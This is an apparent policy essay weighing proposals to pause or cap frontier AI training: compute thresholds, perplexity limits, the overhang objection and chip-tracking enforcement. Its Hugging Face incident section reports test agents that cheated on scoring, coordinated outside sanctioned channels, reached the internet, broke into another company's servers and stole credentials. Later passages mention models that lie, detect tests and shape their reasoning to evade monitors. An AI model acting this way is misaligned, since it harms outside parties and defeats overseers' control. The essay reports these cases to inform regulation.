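Nobody can set a model's goals by hand or read them from its parameters. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems in systems powerful enough that humanity could not recover from a failure, and they argue that developers are already failing at easier ones. Users can still get models to produce material that developers tried to rule out, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users.

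Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. But in his November 2026 essay, he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can inspect the model's inner workings, and whether it is willing or obliged to hold the model back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He writes that nobody can reduce the risk to zero, but that the right choices can make it "very small". This is partly why he calls stopping undesirable as well as infeasible.

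Amodei doesn't name a method that ensures models have the intended aims, so he doesn't rebut the second claim as worded. But he denies that developers need such a method before they continue. He expects safety methods to improve alongside the models, if the models improve slowly enough. Scher and colleagues want a solution first because they doubt that anyone could correct a mistake later.

Some developers hope to use AI to solve the alignment problem. OpenAI once had a team devoted to automating alignment research, and Anthropic has made it a key focus. If it worked, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Human researchers would also have to trust the AI doing the work, or find a way to get useful results from AI they could not trust. Scher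 and colleagues concede that the plan might succeed if carried out by companies far more cautious than today's, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

### Harm before release: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's fullest account, traces the behaviour back to training. In May and June, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models it never intended to release. It ran many copies as separate agents, and in many exercises they had no internet access and no way to communicate. On 12 May, one agent left a note asking the others for a missing file. By the end of the month, agents were exchanging messages and had reached the internet.

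An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security problems did not know how much the agents were communicating. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing.

The tests measured how well the models could attack software, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see everything the models could do. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck started looking for a way to cheat, and on 8 July they set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used it to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR.

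The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied some private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. Some refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical". The attack was unnecessary for most of the agents, which already had the answers they needed but had wrongly concluded that the scoring system would reject them.

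Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described more than 17,000 recorded events and unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and by then agents had also gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but The Record, in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, expected questions about liability.

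A rule on release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Safeguards on released models even hindered the victim, Hugging Face, which first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines.

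OpenAI deactivated the research model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI also paused because an upcoming model, Astra, which played no part in the attack, seemed to have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's internal safety policy. The company kept its largest planned run on hold and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Closer monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

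Anthropic and Meta reported escapes similar to OpenAI's during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

OpenAI's findings are the best argument against using the incident to justify a ban. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its public models, attempts to compromise infrastructure in some cases fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. On this evidence, a law could let companies train the models but require them to guard and monitor their internal tests.

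That would probably have prevented this attack. It's less certain that it would prevent the next one, because OpenAI had improved the monitors used in its investigation with hindsight, and a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to spot. The people who received the early signs in May also failed to act on them. Scher and colleagues add that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as the training of others like it. The incident clearly shows that harm can begin inside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that forbidding the model is the only remedy.

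### Failures that leave no second attempt

Hugging Face recovered by shutting out the intruders, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials, and OpenAI changed how it tests. People have made many dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents in this way. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even the wars, cyberattacks and biological weapons that advanced AI might bring. They make an exception for an AI system that takes control, because people could no longer correct the mistake.

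They also doubt that better defences could replace a halt. Attackers may benefit from a new ability before defenders do, even if defenders eventually gain the advantage. Some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may never have a good defence.

Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect smaller disasters to come first and make governments act. The panel's forecasts suggest that there would probably be at least one serious warning before the worst case. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, but only a 5% chance, even with rapid progress, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by then.

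Governments might still fail to act on a warning. The panel sees only an even chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and made some sacrifices in response, but it had overlooked earlier signs for weeks. It also acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one. An incident involving a system that cheats on tests may reveal little about one that can hide its aims.

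The risk of permanent failure is a good reason to stop training short of the point where a system could take control. Well below that point, developers can still learn by ordinary trial and error. But nobody knows where the point is, so a cautious legislator would have to leave a wide margin.

### The price of stopping

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a science and technology policy think tank, attacked the Sanders–Casar bill as soon as its sponsors announced it. In *Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness* (2026), ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. He says AI's benefits "are already tangible", while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside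 more capable systems, and warns that China would not stop just because the United States did.

Castro's comparison is uneven. The tangible benefits come from existing systems, which most compute caps would leave running, though the Sanders–Casar bill might not. A cap would give up the benefits of *future* systems. Those benefits are also predictions, but they may be good ones. Amodei, a former biologist, entered AI because he expected it to become the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments, and a patient who needs such a treatment cannot wait decades for it.

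Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. The financial cost could be large. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that expectations about AI now support roughly 40% of the American stock market, and that a third of the country's wealth is in those shares. Companies could still sell their existing models under a ban, so some of that value would remain, but much of it presumably depends on hopes for better models.

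The Free State Foundation (2026) argues that a federal bill to introduce licences for AI would hurt start-ups even more than established developers, which may cope with the burden. A compute cap requires less paperwork than a licence, but it could protect established firms more firmly. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, companies could keep running models that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, but nobody could train a new competitor of the same size. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would have the opposite effect at first, because newcomers would have room to catch up while the largest companies ran into the limit.

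A simple inequality shows what the comparison of costs depends on. Counting only lives, a halt is worthwhile if

Δp × L > b × T

Here Δp is the amount by which the halt reduces the probability of a catastrophe, L the number of people the catastrophe would kill, b the number of lives better AI would save each year, and T the length of the halt in years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Suppose a halt reduced the risk by the full 8 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, the halt would save 64 million lives on average. If better AI would have saved six million lives a year, a halt of eleven years would cancel the gain.

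Scher and colleagues start from a 10% chance of extinction. If a halt removed all of that risk, it would save an expected 800 million lives, not counting people who would have been born later. The same medical losses would take more than 130 years to cancel that gain. A halt lasting decades looks more harmful than helpful under the lower estimate, but clearly justified under the higher one. All of these numbers are uncertain, especially the number of lives that AI might save. In either case, Δp is the reduction in risk, and most of the danger will remain when the halt ends if nobody learns to align AI during it.

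### The overhang objection

Some critics think a pause could increase the danger. While a law limits the size of training runs, manufacturers may keep making chips and researchers may keep improving their methods. When the law ends, companies can use all the accumulated chips and methods at once. Critics call this accumulated potential an overhang.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at fourfold a year. If both trends continued through a five-year pause, the first unrestricted run afterwards could use about 1,000 times more compute, with methods 243 times more efficient. Together, these would multiply effective compute by nearly 250,000. Developers might then skip the many intermediate models they would have built without a pause, and lose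 the chance to learn from the failures of each.

A real pause would slow both trends. Companies that may not train larger models have less reason to buy chips, although they would still need many to serve customers. Governments can also restrict computing power and research directly. The Data Center Moratorium Act would slow the growth in computing power but do nothing to restrict research into better methods. Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict that research and monitor chips, but let companies keep using them. They admit that a country that abandoned the treaty might therefore need little time to build a dangerous system. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more, but the world would lose much of the use of the AI it already has.

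Governments could also lift a cap in steps, perhaps allowing ten times more compute each time and testing the new models before going further. Companies would then build the intermediate models that critics worry a pause would skip. This would work only if governments ended the pause deliberately, because companies could make the whole jump at once if a treaty collapsed or a new Congress abruptly repealed the law.

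The length of a pause also matters. At these rates, the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter would have allowed a build-up of about 3.5 times, too little to make much difference. The objection is strongest against a long halt that leaves research and chip production unrestricted and then ends suddenly.

### A permanent ban, a conditional pause or slower progress

The five claims do not justify a permanent ban. The second concerns the methods known today, and it would no longer support a ban if researchers found a method that worked. Supporters of a permanent ban have to show either that no method could ever work, or that superintelligence would be unacceptable even if it did what its developers wanted.

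Sanders makes something like the latter argument when he says that humanity's future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", as Axios reports. He also describes superintelligence as a mind that could operate "beyond our control". His bill would also ban a system that people could control, and a permanent ban on that is harder to justify than one on a system that is uncontrollable by definition. Scher and colleagues share the worry about power, since as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They treat this as a problem for governments to solve during a halt.

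If all five claims hold, they support a conditional pause. The possibility of permanent failure is a reason to act early, and the possibility of harm inside the laboratory is a reason to intervene at training instead of release. Scher and colleagues' conditions for lifting the halt include progress on alignment, and may also include strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

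Some people accept the danger but expect safety work to catch up while models improve. Their view supports only slowing progress, and many of them build the models. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for an international framework that could slow development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says his company helped with the wording. The signatories argue that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. In June 2026, Anthropic went further and called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

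OpenAI slowed down on its own in August, but only briefly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both delaying some models but that neither was stopping. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, and it released the model in early September. A delay of a few weeks can be long enough to install better monitoring, but it is far too short for the years of successful alignment research that Scher and colleagues would require.

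## Does limiting scale limit capability?

A halt of several years would give safety researchers the time they want only if AI abilities stayed roughly the same. A compute cap limits the number of operations in a training run, but developers have at least six ways to improve their systems without a larger run, only some of which would count towards a cap.

### What a cap would count

The largest gap in a compute cap is algorithmic progress. A better model design, or a better rule for adjusting the model's parameters, lets the model learn more from each operation. A cap limits only the number of operations, so it would not account for this improvement. Epoch AI calls this a gain in "software efficiency", meaning that developers reach the same capability with less compute.

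Better data can also improve a model without adding training compute. The estimate C ≈ 6ND includes the number of tokens, D, but not their quality, so a developer who replaces a trillion tokens of advertising copy with a trillion tokens of worked solutions trains a better model with the same C. If another AI model writes the solutions, running that model also takes compute, which may or may not count toward a cap. Aguirre's cap could include it because it covers the total compute behind a model's output. Scher and colleagues' draft counts computation that changes the new model's parameters, so it might not.

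Reinforcement learning does change the parameters, and both that draft and California's SB 53 count it. A law that measured only pretraining would miss it. Even under a law that counts all training, a developer near the limit could pretrain a smaller model and use the saved operations for reinforcement learning, if that gave a better result.

Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a stronger one. The compute used to train the small model counts towards the cap, but the far larger amount used to produce the stronger model normally does not. Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave existing large models running, so companies could use them to train new models below the cap. A model trained only by imitation is unlikely to become much more capable than the one it imitates. Distillation would therefore mostly help capped models catch up with the best existing systems.

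A developer can also keep training a model it already has. If the law adds the new operations to the old total, a model at the limit cannot legally be trained further. Scher and colleagues' draft instead limits each further run to 10^23 FLOP, which would be 2.5% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 originally.

Finally, a trained model often does better on hard problems if it can compute for longer. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP for a thousand-token answer. A thousand attempts at a problem, each with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, would take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or two millionths of the model's training compute. A cap on training does not limit this use. Aguirre's second limit, on running speed, does apply, but at 10^20 FLOP per second it would allow all thousand attempts in about a seventh of a second.

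Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning, and together the two seem to have improved capability a lot. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

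nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun that year and still growing, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Both may have done so by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning. A rival explanation credits Anthropic's jump to AI agents that help its staff write code. A well-drafted cap would count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but it would not count better ideas that researchers found with an AI's help.

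### How long a fixed cap would hold

Suppose an ability takes C operations today, the cap is K, and better methods divide the requirement by r every year. A model with that ability becomes legal after t years:

t = log(C / K) / log(r)

If the ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the compute it requires has to fall by a factor of 100 to fit under Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how long that would take at three rates of decline.

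| Yearly fall in the compute required | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold estimate for the rate of software improvement, which nobody can observe directly. Epoch AI uses the trend in leading models' capability and data on their training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. The division is bound to be rough because companies were increasing their compute and improving their software at the same time.

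Evidence from November 2026 could point to faster efficiency gains. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster. But loss falls with larger training runs as well as with better methods, so these figures don't measure efficiency alone.

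The faster trend may also be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then used computing power it already had. Such a catch-up would look like a faster trend for a few months and then fade.

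Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. A legislator who set a cap assuming a threefold rate would have to be ready for a much higher one.

Even so, a fixed cap would slow progress. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year while methods improve threefold, the largest runs become effectively twelve times bigger each year, and a tenfold increase takes about eleven months. If a cap froze compute and research continued at the same pace, the same increase would take 25 months. Research might also slow, because developers test some new methods in large runs that the cap would forbid.

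### Anthropic's disclosure

That comparison assumes that the best models owe much of their improvement to ever larger training runs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a reason to doubt this on 4 December 2026, when he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. He attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also expected progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

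McCandlish confirmed that the figure covers reinforcement learning and the other stages after pretraining, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports. It describes the compute used to train each model, which is what a compute cap would limit, rather than Anthropic's total compute use. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a great deal of it.

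"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov supposes, for illustration, that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and guesses that new methods in 2026 made pretraining about three times more efficient. A developer would then still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5. These are an outsider's informed guesses, but the efficiency figure agrees with the older threefold estimate.

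According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a company that didn't limit the speed of its research might still stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. If he is right, a cap at that level could leave the leading companies almost unconstrained, and Aguirre's cap is ten times as high.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop Anthropic from training models like those it released in 2026, but for less time than the table suggests if those models took well under 10^26 FLOP. If a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute needed to train one like it would have to fall by a factor of 30 to fit under the cap. That would take 3.1 years if the compute needed falls threefold each year, and about a year and a half if it falls tenfold.

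### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's Pachocki would measure the result of pretraining instead of the number of operations used. His measure is perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, a kind of average probability, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. The model was as unsure as if it had to pick from four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

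The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. On OpenAI's sample of its own code, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best released model, had 0.761. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from 2.47 to 2.14. An unreleased model from November had reached a loss of 0.732.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large amount of data. Most other techniques, he writes, only make use of what this training produced. Perplexity therefore summarises a broad range of abilities in one number. It can also still distinguish between models when they answer nearly every question on a test correctly. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before reinforcement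 learning begins, which carries its own risks.

He proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike a compute cap, such a limit would account for most algorithmic progress in pretraining, because a better method lowers the loss even with the same number of operations. A developer could also watch the loss during a run and stop when it reached the limit.

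On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

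Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman think humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their argument for a limit would therefore still apply if the alignment problem were solved.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because it depends on the test data and on how each model splits text into tokens. For example, if one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, while another treats the word as a single token and gives it 1/4, both give the whole word a probability of 1/4, but the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second a perplexity of 4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thinks these differences make perplexity hard to use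 in regulation, but still considers it highly useful for tracking one company's progress over time. A common limit would need the same test text for every company and a measure that doesn't depend on how each one splits words.

### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic responded with its own data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

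The first is that it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from Kaplan's charts, as 机器之心 reports them. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Only losses from the same company are comparable, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
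|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A compute cap of 10^26 would probably also have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, since CSIS counted three models above that level, including GPT-4.5 but not o3.

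The same table also partly supports Pachocki. The two newest models have by far the lowest losses for their companies and by far the highest scores. Loss is a poor guide to differences between models with similar pretraining, but a much better guide to differences between generations several years apart. GPT-5.2 is an exception. thezvi notes that its pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which is almost three years older, so OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through post-training and reasoning.

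In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post from November 2026, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. Ivanov therefore estimates that about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%) would continue under a fixed perplexity limit.

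Ivanov isn't sure that the result holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Under a real limit, companies would move researchers and computing power from pretraining to the stages that the limit doesn't cover.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their models' loss higher than it needs to be. This is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer might change how it lowers the learning rate near the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. The loss would be higher, but the model might be just as capable after reinforcement learning. This could happen without deliberate cheating. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company has little reason to keep it low. Making the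 finished product perform badly on tests of ability would hurt the company much more.

Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some of the text, but it can still be as capable as any other model. An inspector would notice that trick, but the subtler choices would be much harder to challenge because a company could give a technical reason for each. A compute cap still has an advantage here, since the number of operations is easier to check from the hardware.

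The third objection is that a limit on loss could make models less safe. Companies would combine smaller pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, and might move ordinary text prediction into that later stage. Anthropic uses thousands of sets of reinforcement learning tasks, and a reward mistake in any of them can teach a model to get high scores in unwanted ways. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, the kind of behaviour Kaplan has in mind.

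Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four Claude models that entered the later training stages together. Models that were better after pretraining scored lower for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan calls this preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, and a model that detects a test may behave well only during it. The evidence is also thin because it covers only four models from one company.

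However, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes this and adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. But he expects the AI models that act as monitors to improve too, and on balance he thinks it is more dangerous to restrict pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. A compute cap that counts both stages would not legally favour either, although companies would still choose whichever gave them more capability per operation.

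Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. Pachocki also wants "other measurements", so the two disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss.

Anthropic has also slowed its own work a little. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

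### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

If many of the most capable models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, laws that apply only from 10^26 will not cover them. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended that duties for large developers begin at 10^25. McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules only because of the higher threshold. He expects the lower one to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently and so would have more of them between the two thresholds.

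David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP he associates with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Small firms and independent developers could then face costs meant for the most advanced laboratories. Rich companies would absorb these costs more easily, so safety rules might protect them from competition.

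Part of Sacks's argument holds up. A thousand H100 chips, costing about $31 million at 2025 prices, could perform 10^25 FLOP in about sixteen weeks at full speed, and a firm could rent them instead. That is far beyond a hobbyist but within reach of a well-funded start-up. His comparison with the frontier is weaker. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of the best models in the world used less than ten times the 10^25 threshold.

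A threshold that triggers legal duties can spare small firms if the law also includes a test of company size, as SB 53 does with revenue and SB 27 does with research spending. Such a test addresses most of Sacks's complaint about the cost of compliance.

A compute cap can't use the same solution. If a cap of 10^25 exempted small companies, a start-up could legally train a model that was forbidden to Google. If it exempted nobody, it would shield established companies from new competitors. Lifland and colleagues' worry about SB 27 also applies, since a skilled developer might build a very capable model just below the cap. Raising the cap forbids fewer harmless models but allows more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Better methods shift this balance every year, even if the cap stays the same.

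### Replies from supporters of a cap

Supporters of caps expected methods to improve, and their simplest reply is to keep lowering the limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the cap must fall at the same rate. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP would drop to about 10^22 after 4.2 years, which sixteen H100s can perform in a week. If the rate were tenfold, this would take two years. The policy would at first cover a few large data centres but eventually extend to a great many small ones, and it would forbid more and more of honest users' ordinary work.

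Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into more efficient methods. Such restrictions could be useful even if they only slowed progress. If they reduced the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take more than eleven years to fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, instead of 4.2. But governments would have to control the spread of ideas as well as hardware, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that recent progress has depended heavily on ideas.

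Others accept that a cap only delays progress and think the delay is worth having. Ivanov says halving the speed of progress is better than doing nothing and may be the right amount of slowing. Amodei hopes for great benefits from an extra year or two, and a cap of 10^24 could provide a longer delay than that even if methods improved threefold a year. The delay would be worth less if safety researchers needed to study stronger models than the cap allows.

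The companies' spending also suggests that scale still matters, since they would have little reason to pay for larger runs if better methods could replace them entirely. Nesov guesses that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has moved to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If that is right, the model would exceed even Aguirre's cap, which would have allowed nearly every model trained so far.

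## How a ban could be enforced, at home and abroad

Training Anthropic's next model would occupy about 360,000 H100 chips for four months at 40% of their rated speed, if Nesov's guess about the model is right. A company could hardly hide a run that large from its own government. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would also forbid runs a thousand times smaller. The United States and China would each want proof that the other was obeying it. Most of that proof would have to come from the chips, which are expensive and which only a few companies can make.

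### Finding the chips

Governments would first have to locate existing AI chips. Scher and colleagues would give this job to intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, which could combine sales records, compulsory reports from owners, power-consumption data, short-notice inspections and whistleblower tips. They argue that a voluntary register would not be enough, because some owners would refuse to join and each government would assume that the other was hiding chips. Tracking only new chips would not be enough either. Although new chips may soon outnumber old ones, the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not on their share of the total.

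New chips are easier to track because so few factories can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Those data centres may be hard to find, and the size of a single building matters less now that developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

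Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, they could estimate each chip's location without entering the building, by measuring how long the chip takes to respond to signals from servers around the world. But the chips would need better protection against tampering before a rival government could trust the results.

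Under the treaty, owners would then have to bring large clusters into monitored sites. Outside those sites, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total performance.

### What 16 chips can do

The time a cluster needs for a training run is

t = C / (n × s × u)

Here C is the number of operations, n the number of chips, s the speed of each chip and u the share of that speed the run achieves. With 16 H100s at a realistic utilisation of 40%, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days. (The earlier figure of a week assumed full speed.)

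| Chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The owner of a permitted 16-chip cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the treaty requires approval, in less than three weeks, probably without inspectors ever knowing. Reaching the absolute limit of 10^24 FLOP would take the same owner five years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. Breaking that limit within a month would take about 1,000 chips. Somebody has to make, sell, deliver and operate those chips, and each step involves records or people who might disclose it. It is therefore reasonable not to monitor clusters within the 16-chip limit, as long as 10^24 FLOP is the amount that matters.

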